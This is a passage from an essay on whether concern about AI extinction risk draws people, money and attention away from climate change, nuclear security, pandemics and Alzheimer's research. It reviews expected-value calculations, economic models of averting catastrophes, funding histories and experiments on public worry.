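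Alzheimer's disease can't cause extinction, because it mostly strikes people over 65. Dementias kill 1.8 million people a year, so a perfect cure for all of them would prevent 180 million deaths in a century. If 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, cutting the risk of extinction by one in 55 million would save as many lives in expectation. An advocate who takes that number seriously should give up a cure for dementia for a reduction in extinction risk that nobody could ever detect. If only the 8.2 billion people now alive count, the cure saves as many lives as cutting extinction risk by more than two percentage points, and almost any funder would choose the cure. Pinker's objection is much stronger for dementia than for pandemics or nuclear war.

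Climate change falls between these cases, and researchers disagree about where. John Halstead, a researcher in the effective altruism movement, concluded in a 2022 report that the existential risk is more like one in 100,000 than Ord's one in 1,000. That same year, Luke Kemp and ten colleagues argued in a scientific journal that researchers had barely studied the worst cases, including extinction. They pointed out that changes in climate contributed to past mass extinctions, and that warming could set off other disasters, such as wars and famines, that would make each other worse.

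Halstead and Kemp disagree partly about what to count. Hardly anyone thinks heat alone would kill everyone. But if warming raises the chance of a nuclear war, a funder has to decide whether to count the deaths under climate or war. Counting them under both will overestimate the total, while counting them only under war will undervalue efforts to limit warming, such as solar panels.

Thorstad argues that weakening the case for AI risk makes work on poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive. If the foundation cuts its estimate of the AI risk by a factor of ten, its AI grant becomes a tenth as valuable, while its Alzheimer's grant keeps its value. But with 10¹⁶ lives at stake, the AI grant is still worth far more.

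### Why a society shouldn't always avert every catastrophe

So far the foundation has judged each problem separately, which works for a budget of $100 million. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that this approach can go badly wrong for a whole society, because paying to prevent one catastrophe leaves less money to prevent the next.

Their simplest example has two catastrophes that will both certainly happen at some later date. Each would halve what people consume. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, both today and at the later date. People value extra consumption less as they grow richer, according to this formula:

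Welfare = −(1 ÷ consumption today + 1 ÷ consumption later)

All the results are negative, and the one closest to zero is the best.

| Choice | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

A society facing both catastrophes would give up as much as 40% of its consumption to prevent one of them. Preventing either one costs 35%, so each project looks worth doing if the other isn't done. But once society has prevented one catastrophe, it would give up at most 33% to prevent the other, so it should prevent only one.

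Willingness to pay falls from 40% to 33% because the threat of a second catastrophe makes the future poorer, and each dollar saved is worth more to poor people than to rich ones. For the same reason, people would give up only 60% of consumption to prevent both catastrophes, rather than 80%.

Society can choose badly if it deals with the worst catastrophe first and then sees what is left. Martin and Pindyck give an example with three catastrophes. If society could prevent only one, it should choose the first. Preventing all three would be better still, but the best choice is to prevent the other two and leave the first alone. No simple ranking gives this answer, so a planner has to compare every possible combination.

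They then try the method on seven real dangers, using numbers that they call speculative. A medium level of risk aversion gives these results:

| Danger | Most that society would pay to prevent it | Cost of preventing it | Worth preventing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadly new virus | 15.9% of consumption | 2% | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 8.6% | 3% | Yes |
| Floods | 6.1% | 2% | Yes |
| Storms | 5.1% | 2% | Yes |
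| Climate catastrophe | 4.8% | 4% | No |
| Bioterrorism | 4.7% | 3% | Yes |
| Earthquakes | 1.1% | 1% | No |

Preventing a climate catastrophe passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, with a benefit of 4.8% against a cost of 4%, but it doesn't make the list. Doubling the level of risk aversion adds it. Society should then prevent the virus, the climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism and floods, but not storms, earthquakes or bioterrorism. In the model, a climate catastrophe has only a 0.4% chance of happening each year but would destroy about a fifth of consumption, and more cautious people worry more about rare, severe losses. Two governments could therefore agree on every fact in the table but choose to prevent different dangers because one is more risk-averse.

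The model also applies to the case Pinker feared, a very long list of dangers. In it, benefits add up while costs multiply. Suppose a society faces 100 dangers that each resemble the earthquakes in the table. Each one passes the test on its own, but after the society has prevented about ten, preventing more would leave it worse off. Preventing all 100 would take 63% of its consumption and leave it much worse off than doing nothing. A planner can therefore reject most of a long list of dangers without disputing the case for any single item.

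Martin and Pindyck model catastrophes that reduce consumption by a fraction and can strike repeatedly, and they convert deaths into an equivalent loss of consumption. They don't include AI or extinction. When projects are small compared with the economy and there aren't too many of them, the ordinary rule that a project is worth doing if its benefits exceed its costs still works. The foundation's grants are this small. A government that wanted to spend 15.8% of GDP on AI safety, as in Jones's baseline case, would have to consider everything else it could no longer afford.

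### How people divide a budget between risks

The value of reducing one extinction risk depends on the others, because surviving one doesn't help people who die from another. If the risks are statistically independent, the chance of surviving them all is the product of the chances of surviving each. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) tested whether people understand what follows from this in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*.

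Suppose humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one danger and a 40% chance of surviving another. One project would raise the 4% to 9%, and another would raise the 40% to 80%. The first project gives humanity a better chance of surviving both dangers, though most people would probably pick the second, which adds 40 points instead of five. The overall chance of survival is 9% × 40%, or 3.6%, with the first project and 4% × 80%, or 3.2%, with the second. The lower the ratio of the current chance of surviving a danger to the improvement money would bring, the more money that danger deserves.

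In the first experiment, each participant played the director of an organisation with $100 million to divide between three risks. They saw how likely each disaster was and how much spending the whole budget on it would reduce that probability. Elga and colleagues analysed answers from 783 Americans, who each did six of these problems. The participants correctly gave more to the risks that money could reduce most, but they spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the dangers that humanity was least likely to survive. On a scale where 1.10 means a perfectly even split, the best answers averaged 0.83 and the participants averaged 1.03.

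A second experiment tested whether people had simply struggled with the arithmetic. One group saw the chances of survival instead of the chances of disaster, and another group also saw the factor by which the full budget would multiply each chance. Neither change helped. The extra factor seems to have confused people, since 59% of that group failed an attention check, compared with about a third of the others. Elga and colleagues suggest that advisers should show decision-makers a few complete budgets, each with its overall chance of survival, instead of asking them to compare the projects one by one.

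The participants were ordinary people with imaginary money, so officials might do better. The dangers in the experiment were also far worse than most estimates of the real ones. If the risk of extinction is 5% from AI and 0.1% from nuclear war, cutting either risk by one chance in a million improves humanity's chance of survival by nearly the same amount. The gain from cutting the AI risk is only about 5% larger, so a funder who ignored the difference would lose very little.

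Spreading money too evenly could lose more value. The experiment assumed that each dollar worked as well as the last. If that were true of real extinction risks, the foundation should put all $100 million into the best project. If returns fall quickly, spreading the money makes more sense. A $100 million grant would be more than three times what philanthropists now give to nuclear security in a year, and the field may not have enough good projects to use it.

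### What $100 million might buy

The foundation can now try to compare all five problems. Every estimate below is illustrative, and each depends on at least one number that nobody has measured.

- **AI.** The chance of extinction is 5%, as before. The grant removes between one part in 50 million and one part in 10,000 of that risk, which covers the bad and good cases from earlier.
- **Nuclear war.** The grant removes the same fractions of a 3% chance of a war that kills five billion people.
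- **Pandemics.** The grant does as much good per dollar as the $400 billion programme that Shulman and Thornley proposed, which is mostly for pandemics, on their cautious and their more realistic estimates.
- **Climate change.** The money prevents a tonne of carbon dioxide for somewhere between $1, which some campaigners for better policy claim, and $100. In 2021 the researcher Daniel Bressler estimated that every 4,434 extra tonnes cause one death by 2100.
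- **Alzheimer's disease.** The grant equals about nine days of US government funding for dementia research. In the good case, it brings forward by nine days a treatment that prevents half of all deaths from dementia. In the bad case, it has a one-in-ten chance of bringing the treatment forward by a day.

The last column of the table adds the 10¹⁶ lives that would follow if humanity survived. The calculation uses a one-in-five chance that a pandemic catastrophe causes extinction, a one-in-1,000 chance of extinction from nuclear war, and a chance between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000 of extinction from climate change. The climate grant reduces the climate risk in proportion to the emissions it prevents, measured as a share of a century of emissions at today's rate.

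| Problem | Lives saved, without later generations | Expected lives saved, with 10¹⁶ future lives |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 8–41,000 | 10 million–50 billion |
| Nuclear war | 3–15,000 | 200,000–1 billion |
| Pandemics | 1,250–6,250 | 500 million–2.5 billion |
| Climate change | 230–23,000 | 25,000–250 million |
| Alzheimer's disease | 250–22,000 | 250–22,000 |

If later generations are not counted, no problem clearly comes first. AI ranks first and pandemics last in the good cases, but in the bad cases pandemics rank first and AI falls almost to the bottom. AI's rank changes because the money removes a different fraction of the risk in each case, while the risk itself stays at 5%. The range for pandemics is narrower because it comes from a single pair of estimates, not because pandemic spending is better understood. Bed nets would save 20,000 lives, which is more than the good cases for nuclear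 war and pandemics and nearly as many as those for climate change and Alzheimer's disease.

Alzheimer's research compares less favorably if we count years of life instead of lives, because its patients are old. If each gains five healthy years, 22,000 patients gain 110,000 years in total, while the ordinary AI grant saves about 270,000. But dementia also takes away years of good life before it kills, and it burdens the people who care for the patients, so counting only deaths understates the good a treatment would do.

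Once the foundation counts 10¹⁶ future lives, Alzheimer's disease ranks last, and even its good case is worse than the bad case for each of the other problems. AI would rank ahead of Alzheimer's with far fewer lives at stake. If the AI grant cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million, it beats the best case for Alzheimer's research once more than 22 billion lives depend on humanity's survival, which is less than three times the number of people alive today. If it cuts the risk by only one in a billion, the threshold rises to 22 trillion. Alzheimer's research could then still do more good under a constant risk of 1% a century, which puts one trillion lives at stake. In the two-century time of perils, 80 trillion lives are at stake, so even a one-in-a-billion cut would do more good than the best Alzheimer's grant.

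## Checking whether people and money are really drawn away

If the foundation makes its AI grant, 200 people will take jobs in AI safety. If the diversion claim is right, this will leave climate change, nuclear war, pandemics or Alzheimer's disease short of talent. To check that, you would need to know how many of the 200 would otherwise have worked on those problems and whether the employers who lost them found anyone as good, neither of which can be learned from a count of the people who work on AI risk.

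Suppose that 110 of the 200 would otherwise have built products at AI companies, 40 would have gone into finance or other software jobs, 30 would have stayed in academic mathematics or philosophy, and 20 would have worked on Pinker's four problems. If nobody replaced those 20, work on the four problems would lose 20 people. If each employer hired the next candidate, who did 90% as much good, the loss would be equivalent to two people. The replacements would leave jobs of their own for others to fill, so part of the loss may end up in a field that nobody had considered.

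AI safety organisations added about 700 staff between 2022 and 2025, which limits how many people they can have drawn from other fields. If all 700 would otherwise have worked in renewable energy, that industry would have lost about 0.004% of its workers. If dementia research costs $300,000 a year per researcher, which is only a guess, the American government pays for about 13,000 researchers, and 700 would be about 5% of them. Philanthropists pay for perhaps 200 people in nuclear security, so another 700 would more than quadruple that number. Diversion could therefore seriously harm a small field. It could also seriously harm a large one if the recruits are much abler than the colleagues they leave behind, and Pinker was worried about clever people in particular.

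### Who else wants the same people

The training programmes that bring newcomers into AI safety recruit heavily from computer science, mathematics and physics. People with those degrees could work on batteries or model the spread of a disease, but AI companies also want them and pay far more than any charity or university. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, which equals the invented foundation's entire budget. If AI safety disappeared, many of its researchers would probably go to AI companies rather than an Alzheimer's laboratory.

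Fear of extinction may also have led people to join AI companies. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of disagreements over safety, and their company now sells some of the world's most capable models. If a physicist joins it to make AI safe and ends up improving a coding product, physics has lost her partly because of existential-risk reasoning. Pinker could fairly count her as a case of diversion. But the company's customers pay her salary, so a funder can't return her to physics by refusing grants to AI safety.

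### 80,000 Hours turns to AI

The clearest public decision to move effort towards AI came from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it announced that its staff would concentrate on helping people prepare the world for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The organisation had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but it would now do less about other problems.

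In a longer version of the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, 80,000 Hours said it would do "little to no investigation" of careers in areas unrelated to AI, and that those areas "will be more neglected" as a result. It kept its old articles online and encouraged others to set up a career service for biosecurity or nuclear security. It also explained that listing a climate job on its job board hardly interferes with finding AI jobs, but working on articles about other subjects takes time away from articles about AI.

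Some readers were upset. One commenter told 80,000 Hours that newer and smaller projects could not replace its reputation and thirteen years of refinement, and that a world about to build AGI needs experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics more than ever. A staff member replied that the organisation had to decide what to do with the staff and website it already had, and that it still considered nuclear and biological risks important. In the post *80000 hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, a self-described newcomer objected to the lack of consultation and reported that about 80% of new podcasts and other content would be about AGI. Another commenter, untanglerfish, asked for a specific promise to return to other causes if, say, AI models failed to reach some benchmark by 2030.

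80,000 Hours openly diverted its own effort, but it is harder to tell whether it diverted anyone else's career. By the end of 2025, it had 50 staff and had surveyed 91 organisations to estimate how many people its job board had placed, according to its *Half-year update*. Testing the diversion claim would also require those employers to know what their recruits turned down.

80,000 Hours attracted some of the talent that documented problems may now lose. One reader in the newcomer's discussion credited its articles with their move from clinical medicine to pandemic work. If the organisation stops publishing such articles, fewer doctors will make that move. Pandemic preparedness will then be worse off than in 2024, but not necessarily worse than if nobody had ever worried about existential risk.

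Effective altruists' opinions have moved in the same direction. Regular surveys of the movement by the research group Rethink Priorities have found falling support for work on global poverty and rising support for work on AI since 2015. Part of the change comes from people who changed their minds, and part may come from newcomers who were already worried about AI when they joined. The surveys mostly record which causes people consider important, and a software engineer who switches from ranking malaria first to ranking AI first may still have the same job.

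### What it takes to move a scientist

Not many established Alzheimer's researchers have probably left for AI safety, because scientists are reluctant to change topics even within medicine. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, measured how scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health offered money for research on particular topics. He found that it takes a lot of money to get a scientist to work on something even slightly different.

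An earlier version of Myers's paper estimated that moving a scientist's research by one standard deviation takes four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year. Myers called a shift of that size "a qualitatively small difference" in the abstract, which Marginal Revolution reprinted in *The elasticity of science* (2018). His estimate implies that a scientist with about $330,000 a year would want about $1.33 million to make the shift. At this price, the foundation's whole $100 million could move 100 scientists that far for one year.

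That is reassuring about mid-career neurologists, but students have no laboratory or reputation to give up. If AI safety takes people from Alzheimer's research, it probably does so before they have published anything on the disease, so a study of grant applicants wouldn't include them. Myers also found that more productive scientists tended to pursue the targeted grants, and that this might more than make up for the extra cost. But a critic could answer that if the same were true of AI safety, the field would attract some of the people other fields need most.

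### When COVID-19 displaced other research

Large-scale diversion does happen, as it did in life-science research during the COVID-19 pandemic. The economists Massimo Riccaboni and Luca Verginer examined 3.6 million papers from before and after the pandemic began. They compared topics related to the virus with unrelated ones to cancel out growth common to all topics. Output on related topics rose 6.5-fold on average, while output on unrelated topics fell by 10–12%. Publications from clinical trials fell by 24%, and grants also moved away from unrelated areas.

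Some of that fall had causes other than diversion. Universities closed laboratories, hospitals suspended trials, and journals may have rushed COVID-19 papers into print ahead of others. An arthritis researcher who couldn't get into her laboratory would have published less on arthritis even if she had no interest in studying the virus. Myers and several colleagues surveyed more than 4,500 scientists in April 2020 and found that their average working week had dropped from 61 hours to 54.

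Even so, the pandemic shows that scientists can change direction quickly if the reason is good enough. The high price that Myers found applies in ordinary times, when a grant is the main reason to move. But a 2025 study by Ryan Hill and colleagues found that the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact their new papers tended to have. This was also true of those who turned to COVID-19.

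The same method would be useless for AI safety at its present size. Even if all 1,100 of its staff had come from biomedical research, they would be far too few to show up among millions of papers, so the lack of a visible dip in Alzheimer's research doesn't show whether AI safety has drawn people away from it. The pandemic also drew scientists towards one of Pinker's documented problems and away from others, possibly including Alzheimer's disease, and few people think those scientists should have stayed where they were.

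### One donor with several causes

Money is easier to track than people, at least within a single organisation. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, funds both AI safety and global health. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. They plan to give away nearly all of their fortune, so whatever they spend on AI will eventually leave less for other causes.

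Open Philanthropy set aside $300 million for charities that GiveWell recommends in 2021 and $350 million in 2022, then planned to give them $100 million a year for the next three years. At $5,000 a life, the $250 million drop from 2022 means 50,000 fewer lives saved each year, unless other donors made up the difference or Open Philanthropy spent the money equally well elsewhere. This looks like the turn away from malaria that Pinker complained about in 2023.

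But AI spending can explain only part of the cut. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the field's funding, estimated that Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023. Even if all of that had come from the malaria budget, it would account for less than a fifth of the cut. When Open Philanthropy first scaled back its plans, in 2022, it blamed a fall in the stock market that had greatly reduced the value of its assets.

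The coming years will be a much better test. Coefficient Giving plans to allocate $1 billion to catastrophic risks, compared with the roughly $750 million it gave to all causes in 2023. If its other grants hold steady, the new money has come from faster spending or new donors. If they fall sharply, Pinker will have a strong case, although malaria isn't on his list. Pandemics are on it, but work on them has gained from the same reasoning, because biosecurity is one of the organisation's main areas of work on catastrophic risks.

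### Who replaced MacArthur's money

The MacArthur Foundation, which had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on nuclear security since the 1980s, left the field just as donors worried about existential risk were growing rich. The foundation's *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls* says it decided at the end of 2020 to stop funding the field after a final $30 million.

None of the MacArthur Foundation's stated reasons for ending its nuclear grants concerns AI. Its *Nuclear Challenges* says the foundation spent $100 million between 2015 and 2020 on a time-limited "Big Bet" to get rid of the material that countries can turn into weapons. Outside evaluators found that the grants had helped keep diplomatic channels open and contributed to small reductions in nuclear material, but they could not see how the grants would lead to an agreement on the material by 2030. The Arms Control Association,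 a grantee that was losing MacArthur's funding, gives the same reason in *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*.

A commenter called BJS disputed part of this below a forum post by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours. BJS pointed out that the evaluators had judged only the bet on weapons material and had warned readers not to apply their findings to the whole field. BJS thought the foundation left because of internal politics and shifting priorities. If so, its exit doesn't prove that nuclear grants don't work. MacArthur Foundation's *Increasing Our Charitable Giving Through 2028* (2026) now lists a programme called "AI Opportunity" among the foundation's Big Bets, but it also lists one called "Climate Solutions", and neither name refers to extinction.

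Donors concerned with existential risk first tried to fill the gap. The Patient Philanthropy Fund, run by the charity Founders Pledge, had its researchers look for good opportunities after MacArthur's exit, as Founders Pledge's *Maximize Your Impact This Giving Season* describes. The fund also helped pay for *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (2022), a report by Alexandra Toma, an expert on peace and security funding. Toma put private spending on nuclear issues at about $47 million a year, including about $15 million from MacArthur. Longview Philanthropy, an advisory group that works on existential risk, expected to give about $10 million a year. That left a gap of only about $5 million from 2024, but Toma still predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain".

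Longview never received the $10 million a year, according to Todd (2024) in *Here’s the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up*. The money was to come from the Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, but FTX collapsed in 2022, after Longview had hired an experienced nuclear grantmaker. Longview had only about $500,000 for nuclear weapons policy in 2023. Open Philanthropy could have stepped in, but it had raised its standards for new grants and chosen to concentrate on AI safety and biosecurity. Todd regretted the gap but doubted that Open Philanthropy was making a mistake.

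Nuclear funding has improved a little since. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) reported that Longview, Founders Pledge and two other funders would spend $10.2 million over two years. In January 2026 they chose their first 12 projects from nearly 500 applications and gave them $5.44 million, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). Longview helped to pay for ten of the 12. However, the individual awards listed in Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation* (2026) show that about $3 million of the $5.44 million came from Carnegie, a traditional foundation that has funded nuclear work since 1983. Longview and the other funders together provided about $2.5 million, a sixth of what MacArthur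 used to give in a year, though they may make other nuclear grants separately.

The effect on the field is hard to measure because total funding varies widely from year to year. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a question on a forecasting site, lists $83.7 million for 2018 and $27.2 million for 2021, a fall of two-thirds while MacArthur was still making grants. Late reporting may explain some of the fall. Grantees told Inside Philanthropy, in *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets*, that nuclear security had the most acute problems of the fields MacArthur was leaving. But MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* found that many of the field's core organisations had made progress in securing new funding.

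Existential-risk donors therefore didn't cause the gap, and they have filled a small part of it. You could still blame Open Philanthropy for preferring AI, but only if it would have given more to nuclear security if nobody had worried about AI, and it might have bought more bed nets instead. Without any concern for existential risk, Longview would probably have had no nuclear programme.

### Whether one appeal takes money from another

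Most donors aren't billionaires, and their giving may work differently. If everyone had a fixed sum to give each year, a successful appeal for one cause would always take money from another. The economists Tatyana Deryugina and Benjamin Marx tested this in 2021 by using American tax records to see how giving changed after deadly tornadoes. Households more than 20 miles from a tornado's path together gave over $1 million extra for each person it killed, and charities in those households' own areas did not lose money. The results rule out other charities losing more than 16 cents for each extra dollar given.

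In Britain, Kimberley Scharf, Sarah Smith and Mark Ottoni-Wilhelm studied people who give through special charity accounts and found that major disaster appeals increased total giving without reducing gifts to other charities. In laboratory experiments where people divide a fixed sum, giving to one charity does tend to reduce gifts to others. The tornado evidence is more relevant to ordinary donors because nobody had fixed their budgets in advance.

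Neither field study covered appeals about extinction. A tornado kills identifiable people on a particular day, and the appeal that follows is temporary. Someone who becomes convinced that AI may kill everyone could change all her giving for life, and we can't learn about people like her from a study of the months after a disaster. She is also more like the donors who matter here, since a few large funders provide most of the money for AI safety.

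### Three experiments on worry about AI

Pinker's 2018 complaint was about the public's limited capacity for worry. The best experiments on this are in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich. They showed participants five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results.

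Hoes and Gilardi ran the experiment three times in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 3,000 people split equally between Britain and America in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's answers, with positive numbers meaning more concern. Because they tested dozens of hypotheses, some would have looked significant by luck, so the last column gives P values corrected for this. Researchers usually treat a P value below 0.05 as significant.

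| Question | Experiment | Scale | Change | Corrected P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI cause existential harm? | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Can AI cause immediate harm? | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How likely is immediate harm? | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
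| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| How serious would immediate harm be? | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If reading about extinction distracted people from present harms, the last seven numbers should be negative, but only one is. In May, the headlines lowered people's rating of how serious immediate harms would be by 0.42 points, which narrowly misses statistical significance after the correction. That was reasonable evidence of distraction until June, when the same question showed a small increase. The June figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so any real fall on that question is probably smaller than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

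That is good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make people forget about deepfakes, but it doesn't cover people who have read about extinction every week for years. All three experiments also took place two years before the panic that followed Coxon's resignation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, points out that the results leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It discusses them alongside the work of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make well-documented harms less visible.

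The experiments also test Ball's complaint, which was about AI's present harms, more directly than Pinker's. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants how important other societal issues were, which is much closer to Pinker's claim, but their article doesn't report the answers. Their data is in a public archive, so somebody could probably check in an afternoon.

The public may also pay too little attention to extinction risk for much to be drawn away from other problems. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about existential risk have failed to mobilise the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They find that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health, and that AI ranks low when people compare it with other public issues. They want campaigners to change their message, so they have some interest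 in finding that the old one failed. The surge of attention in September 2026 may have changed the ranking.

Companies could benefit from talk of extinction even if it doesn't distract the public. Swoboda and colleagues break that argument into steps and find several of them weak. They say a simpler explanation for the excitement about AI after 2022 is that ChatGPT impressed people. They concede that technology executives who oppose regulation while promising to regulate themselves could distract from present harms. That would be a reason to distrust the executives, but it isn't evidence that extinction talk has drawn people or money away from Alzheimer's research.

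### Testing the finite pool of worry

Psychologists called Pinker's idea the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis long before he used it. The hypothesis is that people can only worry so much, so a new fear crowds out old ones. In a frequently cited example, researchers gave farmers in Argentina a forecast of bad weather. The farmers became more worried about the climate and less worried about politics, although politics had not become any safer.

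The pandemic was a much larger test, because almost everyone gained a new worry in the same few weeks. Darrick Evensen and colleagues asked the same 1,858 people in Britain about climate change in April 2019 and again in June 2020. Respondents' concern about the climate had not dropped, although it should have if the pool of worry were finite. Matthew Sisco and colleagues also found little sign in their surveys that worry about the virus reduced worry about the climate.

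Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh found that people posted less about climate change on Twitter when COVID-19 was at its worst. [Sisco's group](#) likewise concluded that attention is limited even if worry is not.

That distinction matters for Pinker's objection because voters can fear both a virus and climate change, but newspapers have limited space and ministers have limited time. If the risk of extinction by AI crowds anything out, it will probably be other issues competing for that space and time, and none of these studies included the people who decide how to divide them.

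### The study nobody seems to have done

The strongest evidence is the least relevant to what Pinker said in 2020. The grades in the table below concern whether people and money are drawn away from his four documented problems, unless the table names another cause.

| What might move | Evidence that it moves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Careers | Almost none either way | Nobody knows what the recruits would otherwise have done |
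| Large donors' money | Suggestive for global health, weak for nuclear security | Few donors, each with several reasons for a change |
| Ordinary donors' gifts | Fairly good evidence against | It comes from disasters, not extinction risks |
| Public worry | Good evidence against | Brief exposure to headlines, or a pandemic in place of AI |
| Time on public agendas | Some evidence for, from the pandemic | No test with AI |

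A good study of careers would be fairly cheap. AI safety fellowships reject many more people than they accept, and applicants who narrowly got in should closely resemble those who narrowly missed. Researchers could ask applicants before the decision which other jobs they were considering, then find out where both groups worked five years later. If 10% of those who missed were then working on the four documented problems, compared with 4% of those who got in, every 100 fellowships would have drawn six people away from those problems. The study would need about 280 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, and several programmes together could supply that many.

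The researchers would then have to ask the laboratories and charities whom they hired to replace those six people. They would also miss anyone who gave up on medicine at nineteen after reading about superintelligence and never applied for anything else. But if nearly all the rejected applicants turned out to be working on products at AI companies, it would be hard to argue that AI safety had drawn people away from work on Alzheimer's disease.

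## Limiting the cost of false alarms

Even if AI safety draws people and money from other work, the sums are still small. Governments have committed far more to preventing catastrophes they feared. In 2018, Pinker listed damaging false alarms that included the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, which began with fears of a mythical "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, and the invasion of Iraq. If expected-value reasoning led to such mistakes, funders have a practical reason to distrust it.

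### Iraq and the one per cent doctrine

In November 2001 the CIA told Vice President Dick Cheney that Osama bin Laden had met Pakistani nuclear scientists shortly before the attacks of 11 September. Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty ...". The journalist Ron Suskind gives this account of the briefing in PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*. He argues that this doctrine guided the policies that led to the war in Iraq, according to WBUR's *Behind Bush's War On Terror* (2006).

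Expected value gives a very different answer. Suppose a nuclear bomb in an American city would do $5 trillion of damage, and a $3 trillion war would certainly prevent it. The war is worth its cost if the bomb is treated as a certainty, but if the chance is 1%, preventing the bomb is worth $50 billion, and the war costs 60 times that. The economists Joseph Stiglitz and Linda Bilmes estimated the cost of the Iraq war at about $3 trillion, and researchers at Brown University estimate that the violence killed roughly 300,000 people.

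Cheney's rule treated a 1% threat as certain, whereas the people Pinker criticised leave the probability tiny and increase the estimated harm. Either change can make almost any response look worthwhile. Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) points out that the Bush administration didn't react to every 1% threat this way, and calls the doctrine a justification for ignoring unwanted analysis. When a rule covers hundreds of threats, officials can pick the one they already wanted to act on.

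The Iraq War is also a poor example of acting on a small probability. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Many people supported the invasion because they thought the danger was likely, so they needed better evidence, and a rule against acting on tiny probabilities wouldn't have changed their minds.

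### What homeland security would have to prevent

By 2009 the United States was spending about $75 billion a year more on domestic security than it had in 2001. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, calculated how many attacks that money would have to prevent to be worthwhile. They used this formula:

Benefit = probability of a successful attack × losses from the attack × reduction in risk

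They assumed that older security measures and a more watchful public had already removed half of the risk, and that the extra $75 billion removed another 45% of the original total. If each attack does $100 million of damage, the spending breaks even at $75 billion ÷ (0.45 × $100 million), or 1,667 attacks a year.

| Loss from one attack | Example | Attacks without any of these measures for the spending to break even |
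|---|---|---|
| $100 million | A car bomb like the one that failed in Times Square in 2010 | 1,667 a year |
| $5 billion | The London bombings of 2005 | 33 a year |
| $200 billion | 11 September 2001 | About 1 a year |
| $1 trillion | A nuclear bomb at a port | 1 every 6 years |
| $5 trillion | A nuclear bomb at Grand Central station | 1 every 30 years |

The record was nowhere near the first two rows. In *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, Mueller and Stewart (2014) counted 54 cases in which Islamist terrorists planned or committed violence in the United States after 11 September. These terrorists killed 19 Americans in twelve years. Security agencies surely stopped some attacks, but they probably didn't stop as many as four a day.

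The same method supports some of the spending. Stronger cockpit doors appear to be cost-effective. The FBI's $3 billion for counterterrorism would pay for itself if an attack on the scale of 11 September would otherwise happen once every 60 years and the spending removed 90% of the risk.

A defender of the whole $75 billion would have to rely on the last row of the table, which assumes a 5% chance each year of a nuclear explosion at Grand Central and spending that reduces that chance by 45%. The benefit would then exceed the cost by about $38 billion a year. Mueller and Stewart note that most of the money went to much smaller dangers. In the Department of Homeland Security's documents, they also found only one published numerical estimate of risk reduction, and no estimate of the likelihood of an attack beyond words such as "high" and "imminent".

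The department often gave possible targets up to 80 points for vulnerability and consequences, then added up to 20 for the likelihood of an attack. A target that nobody would ever attack could therefore score 80 out of 100. If officials had multiplied by the probability of an attack, as expected value requires, it would have scored zero. The expected-value method that Pinker criticises would have helped to prevent this serious case of overspending on a feared disaster.

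### The year-2000 bug

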